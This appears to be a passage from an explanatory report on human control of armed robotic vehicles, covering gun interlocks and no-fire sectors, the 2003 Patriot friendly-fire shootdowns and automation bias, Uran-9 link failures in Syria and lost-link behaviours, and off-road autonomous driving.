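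Another device compares where the gun is pointing with where the crew has told it to point, and cuts the trigger circuit if the two differ. If the gun swung through 90 degrees in two seconds, an average of 45 degrees a second, a cut-off set at 2 degrees would act after 0.04 seconds, before the barrel could fire another shell. The device needs its own angle sensor on the gun, because a sensor on the gears could give a false reading if the gearbox broke.

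The layout of the guns also mattered. The instructors had put the eight guns in a straight row, so when the faulty gun pointed left, the other seven were in its line of fire. About 28 soldiers, four per gun, were working there, and the burst killed or injured 24 people. Wider spacing in the same row would have helped only a little because the shells travel for kilometres, but a staggered layout would have left fewer people in any one line. The crew could also have tested the repaired gun without ammunition, or fired its first rounds after everyone else had moved behind cover.

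A fault can also stop a gun from firing. Janes describes a demonstration at which a modern 35 mm turret made by Rheinmetall, the German company that took over Oerlikon's gun business, failed to fire. Rheinmetall blamed a defective pin in the hand controller. Such a failure could be fatal under air attack, which is one reason soldiers may resist safeguards that stop a gun too readily.

### On a vehicle that moves

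At Lohatlha the guns, crews and targets all stayed in place, so one set of stops could have served all morning. On a vehicle, the stops turn with the hull. If a UGV faces north with stops 30 degrees to either side, friendly soldiers 50 degrees to its right are safe. But if it turns 25 degrees right to get round a boulder, its gun can reach from 5 degrees left of north to 55 degrees right of it. The soldiers are now within that arc, even though the stops have worked perfectly.

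Stops on the hull therefore protect whatever keeps its place relative to the vehicle, such as its own aerials or soldiers who walk directly behind it. Protecting anyone else takes a no-fire sector that a computer keeps redrawing from the vehicle's position, its heading and the last known positions of friendly soldiers. Each of these may be wrong, so the sector needs a margin:

width of sector = 2 × (arcsin(position error ÷ distance) + heading error)

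Suppose that satellite positioning is out by 5 metres and that a soldier has walked for ten seconds at 1.5 metres per second since last reporting a position. The position error is then up to 20 metres. With a heading error of 3 degrees, one soldier blocks this much of the gun's arc:

| Distance to the soldier | Width of the no-fire sector |
|---|---|
| 200 m | 17° |
| 100 m | 29° |
| 50 m | 53° |
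| 30 m | 90° |

A few soldiers close by could block the gun almost completely. If the link fails and their positions stop arriving, the blocked sectors have to keep growing. After a minute without an update, the soldier 100 metres away would block about 150 degrees. A commander in a fight would be tempted to shrink the margins or switch them off.

One way around this is to let the vehicle fire only when it has stopped, and to set the sectors again at each halt. The engineers behind SWORDS had already disabled firing on the move, though for a different reason. The cut-off that compares the gun's direction with the operator's command also works on a moving vehicle, provided that a gyroscope measures the gun's direction relative to the ground. It doesn't need to know where people are, but it only prevents firing when the gun points away from the commanded direction, so it doesn't help if the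 operator aims at the wrong person. The no-fire sectors can also fail to prevent that mistake, because civilians and surrendering enemies do not send the vehicle their positions.

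## Patriot missile batteries, 2003: operators who could veto and did not

Unlike civilians and surrendering enemies, military aircraft carry equipment that identifies them to their own side. Even so, in the first two weeks of the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three crew members. Soldiers were supervising the batteries both times and could have stopped them from firing.

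The operators of a Patriot battery sit at screens in a cabin on a truck. Few other weapons that can fire by themselves under human supervision have such a well-documented record in war. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence systems, treats them as a precedent for autonomous weapons. Although a Patriot battery is not a robot vehicle, an armed UGV that fires unless someone vetoes it would depend on its supervisors in much the same way.

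### The two firing modes

A Patriot's radar follows objects in the sky, and its computer classifies them by their flight path and other features. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air-defence systems, describes two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, the battery needs an operator's approval to fire, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator vetoes the shot. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

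Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the computer has to tell missiles from friendly aircraft. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's Scud missiles left operators too little time to handle each step themselves. Despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came out of the war convinced that automatic mode worked.

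### The Tornado, 23 March

At 2.48 a.m. local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for them. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically. They got no answer and fired. The missile killed the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams (Ministry of Defence, *Operations in Iraq*).

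Aircraft and batteries could use two kinds of IFF, but neither identified the Tornado that night. The battery's encrypted system was working, but the Tornado's did not reply. The inquiry thought a power failure was the most likely reason, and found that some such failures might not trigger a cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. Loading it might not have helped, since a power failure could have disabled both systems on the Tornado.

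The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was also very broad. The programmers had based it on missiles from around the world, and the inquiry thought they should have based it on those Iraq was known to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. With a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would probably have recognised the Tornado as friendly.

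Waiting would probably have prevented the shootdown, because the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

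It is not entirely clear whether the crew failed to veto the launch or mistakenly approved it. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, whereas Hawley treats the shootdown as a failure of automatic mode. The difference may not have mattered much, because a crew that accepts the computer's classification will either launch the missile or let it launch, depending on the mode.

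### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders told the batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but nothing would fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This worked rather like a firing interlock and gave officers time for a second look, until a single order undid it ten days later.

Just after midnight, two F/A-18s were flying near Karbala in central Iraq on their way back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings. One battery mistook a jet for a ballistic missile and told the command centre, which labelled it a missile too. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front made the same mistake and decided the missile was heading for its own position, and each report made the others more confident.

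The officer in charge at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the officer only wanted to prepare the launchers, and did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Lieutenant Nathan White, the 30-year-old pilot of one of the jets, died.

According to Central Command, however, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The two accounts also disagree about what was on the screen. Central Command's investigators concluded that the operators had mistaken White's jet for a missile. According to Hawley, radar interference had created a track where there was nothing, and the Patriot missile's seeker then searched for a target and found the jet. Better records might have settled the question, but *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) reports that the battalion's data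 recorders were not working. Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, had travelled with the battalion and relied on unnamed Army sources for the account of the shootdown.

Nobody has published the number of seconds the crew had. Riggs's sources said that pressing one control would have shown whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft, but the crew fired before anyone could look. About 100 miles (160 km) to the south, another battery's screen began showing the second F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Its officers had more time because they were further back. Despite an order to launch, they checked the flight data and held fire.

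The next day, fifteen missiles appeared at once on the screen of the battery that had shot down White. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and was free to fire, but its officers did not, because they no longer trusted the system. If Riggs's sources were right, soldiers with the same equipment could veto an engagement once they had time to check or a reason to doubt the system.

### Why the crews did not say no

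Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching a screen where almost nothing happens, and when a problem arises, they take longer to understand it than someone who has been in control all along. One person supervising several armed vehicles, as in DARPA's 2026 experiment at Fort Knox, might have to deal with more than one of them in that minute.

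The crews also had little independent information. The battery that shot down the Tornado was nearly cut off from its headquarters. In the F/A-18 case, if interference had affected both radars, the agreement between two batteries was much weaker evidence than it seemed. This is the same common-cause problem as in SWORDS, but it affected people rather than circuits.

The computer had been making mistakes for months, so it is harder to argue that the crews trusted it because they had never seen it err. A Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missiles before the war, but an internal Army report found that nobody had warned the units in Kuwait. Riggs was in a battalion operations centre in Kuwait when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly brought down an F/A-18. Raytheon's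 trainer could not reproduce the false tracks in exercises, so the soldiers could not practise recognising them.

Hawley puts most of the blame on training. After 1991 the Army shortened it and gave the job to less experienced crews, who practised fixed drills and moved to other posts before they had mastered the work. Skills also fade when they are seldom used, and the system left operators little to do by hand. Hawley had warned the Army about these problems in a 1992 paper. More than a decade later, a technical specialist on the investigation told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon is in practice fully automated if its crew is poorly trained.

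An opposing view is that the Army's mistakes began long before operators used the system. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of four cases to support a theory that flawed acquisition and software development contribute to military accidents. Hawley partly agrees, saying that the Pentagon usually tests how people will use a system when it is too late to redesign it. On this view, the operators could not have solved the problem by being more vigilant, though the battery that checked its data and held fire suggests that vigilance still helped.

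### Why a 99 per cent accurate computer is usually wrong

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days of the war and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas under Patriot protection. Suppose that a computer correctly classifies 99 per cent of missiles and 99 per cent of aircraft, and makes one decision about each. It will raise an alarm for about 8.9 of the nine missiles (9 × 0.99) and for 410 of the aircraft (41,000 × 0.01). The chance that any particular alarm is real is:

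8.9 ÷ (8.9 + 410) ≈ 2%

The computer mistakes only a small share of aircraft for missiles, but there are so many aircraft that these false alarms far outnumber the real missiles. The next table shows how much this depends on the ratio of aircraft to missiles.

| Situation | Real alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training drill with 50 missiles and 50 aircraft | 49.5 | 0.5 | 99% |
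| Iraq, with 9 missiles and 41,000 flights | 8.9 | 410 | 2% |
| Iraq, with a second, independent check that is also 99% accurate | 8.8 | 4.1 | 68% |
| Iraq, with one check that is 99.98% accurate | 9.0 | 8.2 | 52% |

A crew that had trained only on the first row would have learned to believe every alarm, which would have been right in the drill. The same habit would be disastrous over Iraq, even with the same computer. A similar problem would arise with an armed UGV in a town if most of the people its camera picked out were civilians.

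By one measure, Patriot was far better than 99 per cent accurate, because it shot down only two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights. But it fired at only nine enemy missiles, so two of its eleven targets were friendly. Each flight could also pass several of the 60 batteries, which gave the computers millions of chances to make a mistake.

An alarm that is probably false may still be worth acting on. If a mistaken shot kills two people and every shot at a real missile stops it, firing at every alarm in the second row saves lives on average when each missile would otherwise kill more than about 92 people (410 × 2 ÷ 8.9). Soldiers expecting chemical warheads could easily have thought the risk worth taking. But a few seconds for the second check, looking up the track's speed, can help more than a better computer. The check removes nearly all the false alarms, which lowers the threshold from 92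 people to about one.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output that one's own check would have shown to be wrong. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's correct advice. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew rejected the computer's correct identification, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026).

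One of the largest experiments on the subject used a task similar to a Patriot operator's. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person had ten more, with seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, they then received advice, which they were told came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

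People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among those who knew least about AI, 25 per cent among those who knew a little more, and 16 per cent among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident. People who had got every practice round wrong also switched more often after AI advice, more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores. But these figures include people who switched to the right answer, so they measure willingness to take advice more than error.

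Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where anyone could check the answer by eye, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages are of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 per cent for a cadet and 18.2 per cent for a civilian, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

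The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to how well the adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when it had been tested extensively and in 4.6 per cent when testing was still under way, while the civilians barely distinguished between the two. Although the cadets were better at resisting bad advice, both groups rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44 to 45 per cent of trials.

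Kahn and colleagues call this the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The result is encouraging, but it does not prove that military training was the reason. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and the civilians had answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The experiment also tested only whether people follow a wrong recommendation, not whether they miss a threat when the computer gives no warning.

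The biggest difference from a Patriot battery is that participants in the experiment had to judge the aircraft before seeing any advice, while the Patriot crews began with a symbol that already called it a missile. The participants also did not think that a wrong answer might get them killed.

### Better displays, training and procedures

Many researchers reply that these failures are fixable, and some evidence supports them. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared three designs that force people to think about a problem with two that only explain the AI's advice. The designs that force people to think could reduce over-reliance, but the researchers expected people to like them less, and a soldier with a minute to decide may like them even less. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, also favours designs that make people verify the answer themselves, while poor explanations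 can increase misplaced trust.

How certain the computer appears to be also matters. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that people misused an overconfident AI's advice 41 per cent of the time, against 28 per cent when its stated confidence matched its accuracy. Only 26 per cent noticed the overconfidence. A display that uses the same symbol for doubtful and certain tracks can therefore lead the operator to trust the doubtful ones too much. But good design has limits, and CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* notes that interfaces can contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

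Training could expose operators to more of the computer's mistakes. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes planting errors in exercises to see whether operators catch them, and gives a military command post as one example. After 2003 the Army did something similar by adding incidents like the two shootdowns to Patriot training and teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army now accepts the system can be wrong. But courses did not get much longer, and by 2017 crews in tests of new software were still making the same kinds of mistake, especially when events departed from the script.

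Other remedies would reduce the burden on the operator. The RAF's commander wanted every aircraft to test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and every IFF failure on a Tornado to trigger a cockpit warning. The Defense Science Board called for safe corridors for returning aircraft and for more operator control over Patriot's main actions.

The US Air Force, which had authority over Patriot's firing, had already gone further by barring batteries after White's death from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Each shot now needed approval, rather than going ahead unless someone vetoed it. The batteries shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war, but they did not fire at anything else either. Getting permission would often have taken too long against a ballistic missile, and the rule went untested only because Iraq fired no more of them at areas Patriot was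 defending.

A human decision to fire can still be wrong. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two Navy F/A-18s and hit one. According to Task & Purpose, investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found that people at several levels could have prevented it. In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es during Iranian attacks, though all six crew members survived, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026) reports that an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 on 4 December 2026 and that its pilot also survived. Neither announcement explains whether a computer's classification played any part.

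## Russia's Uran-9 in Syria: what a vehicle does when the link fails

The Patriot crews who failed to veto a launch still had working controls. In Syria, Russian operators of the Uran-9, an armed ground robot, lost control of it 19 times during trials, twice for up to an hour and a half. Each time, what the vehicle did next depended on how it was programmed to respond to a lost link.

### What the trials found

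The Uran-9 is a 12-ton tracked vehicle about 5 metres long. It carries a 30 mm cannon, a machine gun, anti-tank missiles and rockets. Its operators sit in a mobile control station. *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (Bendett, 2018) gives the intended control range as 3 km, or 6 km for a team of vehicles.

Andrei Anisimov, a senior researcher at the Russian Defence Ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute, presented the trial results at a conference in St Petersburg in April 2018. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* lists the main findings:

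- Among low buildings, operators could keep control only to an average of 300 to 500 metres.
- They lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half.
- The cannon had six "delays" and one complete failure.
- The sights could not identify targets more than 2 km away.
- The gun and sights had no stabilisation, so the vehicle could fire only when stationary.
- The rollers and suspension springs were unreliable.

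A range of 300 to 500 metres is 10 to 17 per cent of the advertised figure. At that distance the control station is within reach of enemy machine guns, which largely defeats the purpose of taking the crew out of the vehicle. Bendett points out that there were signs of some of this in an earlier test video, which showed the Uran-9 in a large open field, firing its machine guns on the move but its cannon only when stopped.

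The figures changed as they were repeated. Army Recognition's *Strong failures of Russian Uran 9 tank robot in Syria* (2018) puts the control range at 33 to 54 metres around high-rise buildings, about a tenth of what Anisimov reported. Defence Blog's *BAE Systems criticizes Russia’s modern unmanned ground vehicle* says that a review by the British arms company mentions noticeable delays after fire commands. The review's other criticisms follow Anisimov's closely, so it may not be independent evidence. The Russian word for a delay is also the ordinary term for a stoppage in a gun, so the six "delays" may have been jams, which are much less dangerous than a gun firing several seconds after the operator gave the order.

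Anisimov's published findings do not define "loss of control". Keller (2018), in *Russia’s Much-Hyped Robot Tank Is Actually Steaming Hot Garbage*, takes it to mean that the vehicle stopped working rather than ran out of control, which seems likely, since nobody has reported a runaway. The findings also omit how long the trials lasted and whether anyone was jamming the radio, so readers cannot calculate how many losses of control to expect per hour.

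The industry's account was more favorable. C4Defence's *Russia’s Uran-9 to be upgraded* (2018) quotes a source who told Jane's that the vehicle had "demonstrated high performance". The source also said engineers were working on its range, response time and bandwidth (the amount of data the link can carry), which suggests that the link had not performed well. StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2019) blames a link with too little bandwidth to run the sensors, driving and weapons at the same time, but names no source.

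### Adoption, and a bigger robot with the same trouble

Anisimov concluded that robots like the Uran-9 would not be ready for ordinary combat for another 10 to 15 years. He recommended that, until then, the army use each robot only once, against fixed and fortified positions, with repair crews close by and other troops alongside.

Russia adopted the Uran-9 anyway nine months later. The head of its manufacturer, Kalashnikov, announced the decision (Task & Purpose), and the first production batch was nearly complete (Military Periscope, 2019). The army still seemed undecided. In October 2021 the commander of the Ground Forces said they would accept the vehicle into service in 2022 and hold large trials to decide how many to buy (Cranny-Evans, Janes, 2021).

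The month before, the Uran-9 had taken part in Zapad-2021, a joint exercise with Belarus. According to Коммерсантъ's *Российские военные впервые применили роботов «Уран-9» и «Нерехта» на учениях* (2021), the Defence Ministry announced that the vehicle had destroyed targets 3 to 5 km away. In Syria, its sights could not identify anything beyond 2 km. Either the sights had improved or the operators already knew where the targets were.

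Kohanets writes in *From Hype to Humiliation* that the Uran-9 has had no verified combat use in Ukraine. Link failures may not be the only reason. *Russian UGV developments influenced by Ukraine War* (European Security & Defence, 2024) argues that Russia had too little time before the 2022 invasion to work out tactics for such machines.

In October 2026 Russia showed a much heavier robot, the Shturm, at an exercise that President Putin attended. It is a converted T-72 tank with a shortened 125 mm gun, and a crew in a command tank behind is supposed to control up to four of them. The institute that reported on the Uran-9 helped develop the concept, according to a Janes report by Cranny-Evans (2021). Spider's Web's *To miał być potężny rosyjski dron z czołgu* (2026) reports that the Shturm stopped responding to commands whenever it went behind an obstacle or a rise. The organisers had to put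 a driver inside. Российская газета's *На учениях ВС РФ появился штурмовой робот-танк* (2026) confirms that the designers had kept seats for a crew. Uko's *Russia's uncrewed robot tank fails during debut military display* (2026) reports that the tank then got stuck in mud with the driver on board.

Russian officials again gave a different account. Yunus-bek Yevkurov of the Defence Ministry said that crewless tanks had proved highly effective and that the ministry was preparing dedicated units for them (Гордеев (2026), in *Евкуров*).

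### Why ground links fail more often than air links

Radio works best when nothing stands between the two aerials. Suppose an operator's aerial is 3 metres high and an 8-metre building stands 250 metres away. A straight line from the aerial that just clears the roof rises 5 metres every 250 metres, so it is 13 metres above the ground at 500 metres from the operator. A drone flying there at a height of 50 metres has a clear path to the operator's aerial, but the building blocks the direct path to a robot with a 2-metre aerial, which is 11 metres below the line.

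Radio waves bend around obstacles to some extent, and low frequencies bend more than high ones. But video needs a lot of bandwidth, which is easier to find at high frequencies.

The curve of the Earth matters less at these distances. With the heights in metres, two aerials over smooth ground can reach each other at roughly:

distance in km ≈ 4.1 × (√height of first aerial + √height of second aerial)

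This gives about 13 km for aerials at 3 and 2 metres, far more than the Uran-9 needed, and 48 km for a drone at 100 metres.

Even flat, open ground weakens the signal. Part of it bounces off the soil and arrives out of step with the direct signal, cancelling much of it. Once the distance is large compared with the height of the aerials, the strength of the signal follows this rule:

signal ∝ (height of first aerial × height of second aerial)² ÷ distance⁴

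Doubling the distance then cuts the signal to a sixteenth of its strength, while the signal to a drone high above the ground falls only to a quarter. At 3 km, the signal to a ground robot is about a thousand times weaker than at 500 metres, even with no buildings in the way.

An attacking robot also drives away from its operator and often towards the enemy's jammers. If it is 2 km from the operator and 500 metres from a jammer as powerful as the operator's transmitter, the jamming it receives can be more than a hundred times stronger than the operator's signal.

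When a link weakens, the video usually fails first, because it needs perhaps a thousand times as much data as steering commands. The vehicle may still be receiving commands from an operator who can see nothing. It needs regular confirmation that its video is reaching the operator, and should treat a loss of video as a loss of the whole link. The stop command should have its own channel so that it can get through when the video can't.

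### What a vehicle can do by itself

The Department of Defense calls the person or software authorised to control an unmanned vehicle the "control entity". When the link fails, a lost-link behaviour makes software the control entity at a time nobody has chosen.

The simplest response to a lost link is to stop, but a robot that stops behind a building stays in the same radio shadow, so the link may never come back. Someone then has to move closer to restore it, which can expose the operator to danger, as the patent *Method for automatic recovery of lost communications for unmanned ground robots* notes. A stopped 12-ton vehicle may also block the only road for the troops behind it. If the enemy reaches the vehicle first, they get its missiles and radio, and perhaps its encryption keys.

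Holding fire when the link fails is a separate choice. The greatest danger is a link that fails in the middle of a burst. If the operator's trigger sends one message to start firing and another to stop, the gun may keep firing until it runs out of ammunition. A safer design sends a stream of "keep firing" messages while the operator holds the trigger, so the gun stops when the messages stop. The vehicle should also need a new arm command each time the link is lost, because a repair crew could be standing in front of the barrel when the link returns and the gun can fire again. The drawback of holding fire is that infantry who were counting on the gun for cover lose it without warning.

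Another patent, *Autonomous behaviors for a remote vehicle*, describes a more ambitious behaviour, which is to wait and then retrace the route. The vehicle records its positions and the time it reached each one. When it loses the control signal, it follows them in reverse until the signal returns. This takes it back to a place where the link worked a few minutes earlier. But another vehicle that has followed it, or a wall brought down by shellfire, may now block the road. If the enemy is also jamming satellite navigation, the vehicle may drift off its old track. It is also heading towards its own troops, who may not know it is coming and may shoot at it. If it turns round to drive back, its gun points at them unless the turret turns the other way.

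*When Good Comms Go Bad* (Ulam and Arkin, 2004) compared several of these behaviours in a simulation. Pairs of robots crossed two urban training sites, each heading for its own goal, and lost contact when something came between them. In the control runs, the robots had no recovery behaviour and carried on.

| What both robots did after losing contact | Robots that reached their goal | Average time to restore the link (simulation steps) |
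|---|---|---|
| Carried on | 95% | 140 |
| Went to the other's last known position | 98% | 69 |
| Retraced their routes | 34% | 80 |
| Climbed to higher ground | 46% | 474 |
| Headed for open space | 25% | 362 |

Retracing their routes restored the link quickly, but the robots then set off again, passed the same obstacle on opposite sides and lost contact once more. Many went back and forth without arriving. When one robot retraced its route and the other stopped to wait, only 13 per cent reached their goals. In teams of four, results were usually better when only the robot that had lost contact tried to restore the link while the others kept going.

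Carrying on does surprisingly well in this table, partly because the simulated robots could navigate by themselves and were not under fire. It makes sense for a supply vehicle crossing a short gap in radio coverage. At 24 km/h, roughly the Uran-9's off-road speed, a vehicle crosses a 200-metre gap in 30 seconds. But when an armed vehicle carries on without a link, no one can call off the mission if civilians come into view. The maker claimed that the Uran-9 could follow a set route and steer around obstacles, but there is no public evidence that it could do so in a Syrian town.

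Finally, the vehicle can disable itself by erasing its encryption keys, locking its engine or blowing itself up. This denies it to the enemy, and Soviet crews were supposed to fire shells into captured teletanks for the same reason. But at least 17 of the 19 link losses in Syria ended within a minute, and a vehicle that destroyed itself at the first interruption would have done so needlessly in each of those cases. An enemy could also make it destroy itself just by jamming the link.

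None of these responses is safe everywhere. A robot on an empty street can wait. One that is blocking a supply column should move, and one that enemy soldiers have surrounded should at least erase its encryption keys. The vehicle cannot easily distinguish these situations. It may be able to distinguish a hill from a jammer, since a hill weakens the signal and a jammer adds noise, but it can't determine whether approaching soldiers are a repair crew. The commander knows more and can set a different behaviour for each stretch of the route before the vehicle leaves, but that plan goes out of date as the battle moves.

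### How long to wait

Ulam and Arkin's robots ignored brief interruptions and reacted only after the link had been down for some time. A longer wait reduces false alarms but delays the response to a lasting failure, as the Uran-9's link losses in Syria show.

Anisimov gave only the maximum lengths. Suppose that the 17 short losses were spread evenly between zero and 60 seconds. If the vehicle reacts after *T* seconds, the number of needless reactions is:

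17 × (1 − *T* ÷ 60)

The next table also gives the chance that a link loss that lasts until the timer runs out is one of the two long ones.

| Timer | Needless reactions | Chance that the loss is a long one | Distance covered if the vehicle keeps moving at 24 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 16.9 | 11% | 2 m |
| 10 s | 14.2 | 12% | 67 m |
| 30 s | 8.5 | 19% | 200 m |
| 50 s | 2.8 | 41% | 333 m |
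| 60 s | 0 | 100% | 400 m |

The self-driving shuttle in the Spanish and Portuguese trial stopped after 0.3 seconds without a link. On these assumptions, the same setting would have halted the Uran-9 during almost every short loss of link, perhaps under fire. A one-minute timer would have avoided all these unnecessary stops, but a moving vehicle would have travelled 400 metres with nobody in control.

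The best timer setting depends on how much harm a needless reaction does. Each extra second on the timer prevents about 0.28 needless reactions (17 ÷ 60) and adds two seconds of delay, one for each long loss. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if a needless reaction does more harm than about 7 seconds of delay in a long loss (2 ÷ 0.28). Driving back along the route needlessly wastes minutes and exposes the vehicle, so it should wait the full minute before retracing. The gun should disarm at once, because rearming it takes only a few seconds and a live gun that nobody controls could kill someone in that time.

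So one vehicle needs several timers. It might disarm and brake within a second, turn back after a minute and erase its keys much later. Nineteen link losses are too few to set these times confidently, and an enemy who learns them could send this vehicle back by jamming its link for 61 seconds.

### Do bad links lead to autonomous weapons?

Many people conclude from trials like these that unmanned vehicles need more autonomy. Hills and jammers will keep breaking the remote-control link, and every simple lost-link behaviour goes badly wrong in some situations. A vehicle could choose better if its software understood more of its surroundings, so designers add software. Once the vehicle can drive itself and recognise targets, a rule that a person must approve each shot looks like the last weakness for a jammer to exploit. Anisimov's remedies went partway towards autonomy. Besides secure communications,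 they included navigation that works without satellites and, eventually, "smart" robots that operate in swarms. Bendett thought the Uran-9 might not show its full worth until it could carry out missions autonomously.

The opposing view is that armies should fix the link. Andrei Tarasenko, a Russian armour specialist quoted by Spider's Web, thought the Shturm made no sense without something like Starlink, the American satellite network. The Shturm's command vehicle had to stay in direct view, 3 to 4 km away. Ukrainian ground robots already use satellite and mesh links. Engineers have demonstrated small robots that follow the lead vehicle and stop where they are needed to relay the signal. A relay on a drone can pass the signal over roofs that would otherwise block it.

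Fibre-optic cable avoids the radio problem. It carries full video, emits nothing for the enemy to detect and cannot be jammed. But a passing tank can cut it, and so can artillery, which cut the Goliaths' cables in Normandy. A robot that retraces its route may also drive over its own cable.

Better links would have helped the Uran-9 a good deal, but they only make failures rarer, so any vehicle that relies on one still needs a lost-link behaviour. The argument for autonomy is therefore strong for driving but much weaker for firing, because approving a shot takes far less bandwidth than steering. Live video might take 4 million bits a second. A single still picture of a target, at 50 kilobytes, is 400,000 bits, which a poor link carrying 50,000 bits a second could deliver in eight seconds. The operator's "yes" or "no" takes almost no bandwidth. A vehicle that drives itself could therefore still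 have a person approve each shot over a link far too weak for remote control.

Eight seconds is a long time in a firefight, enough for someone to walk 12 metres. Heavy jamming could also block that small amount of data, and some commanders will find it hard to accept a gun that doesn't fire. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 includes rules on what a weapon may attack after it loses contact. But to survive a lost link, the vehicle has to find its own way out, possibly over ground as bad as the mud that stopped the Shturm.

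## Driving off-road with no one steering: the RACER programme and Ukraine's supply robots

In October 2026 a Ukrainian supply robot covered a 20 km route in the Kharkiv sector, and its operator steered for only 1.4 km of it, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026). The Pentagon's research agency DARPA had already ended RACER, a programme whose vehicles drove off-road at up to 48 km/h with no one on board. Software of this kind could drive a vehicle out of a radio shadow like those in Syria. But it still meets ground it can't handle, and then someone who hasn't been driving for a long time has to take over.

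### How the software drives

*AlphaTruck* (2026), which describes a one-fifth-scale research truck, divides off-road driving into sensing, finding the vehicle's position, planning and acting. The truck does all four on board because satellite positioning and radio are often unreliable away from roads. Even a good radio link could not carry the raw sensor data. According to DARPA (2022), a RACER vehicle collected four terabytes an hour. That is about 8.9 billion bits a second, or roughly 2,200 times the rate of live video at 4 million bits a second.

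The main sensor is usually a lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses to measure the shape of the ground. Cameras add colour and texture, which help distinguish a bush from a boulder of the same size.

Without satellite signals, the vehicle estimates its position from its own movement. It counts the turns of its wheels, measures turning and acceleration with inertial sensors, and tracks how the camera image shifts from frame to frame. Small errors build up. A one-degree heading error puts the estimated position 17 metres off after a kilometre. The vehicle can correct this drift by matching its sensor data to a stored map. Inside GNSS's *DARPA's RACER Autonomy Stack Shows Ground Vehicles Can Navigate Without GPS* presents RACER alongside such methods as a way to keep driving when satellite signals are lost.

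The software then divides the surrounding ground into a grid and gives each square a difficulty score, low for firm, level ground and very high for a tree or a drop. Distant squares are the hardest to judge. *RoadRunner* (2024) trained a network to predict, from the vehicle's distant view, what the vehicle later measured up close. The network's average squared error was about half that of an older system (0.0113 against 0.0216). The older system already found nearby hazards reliably, and the network was better at spotting them only beyond 25 metres.

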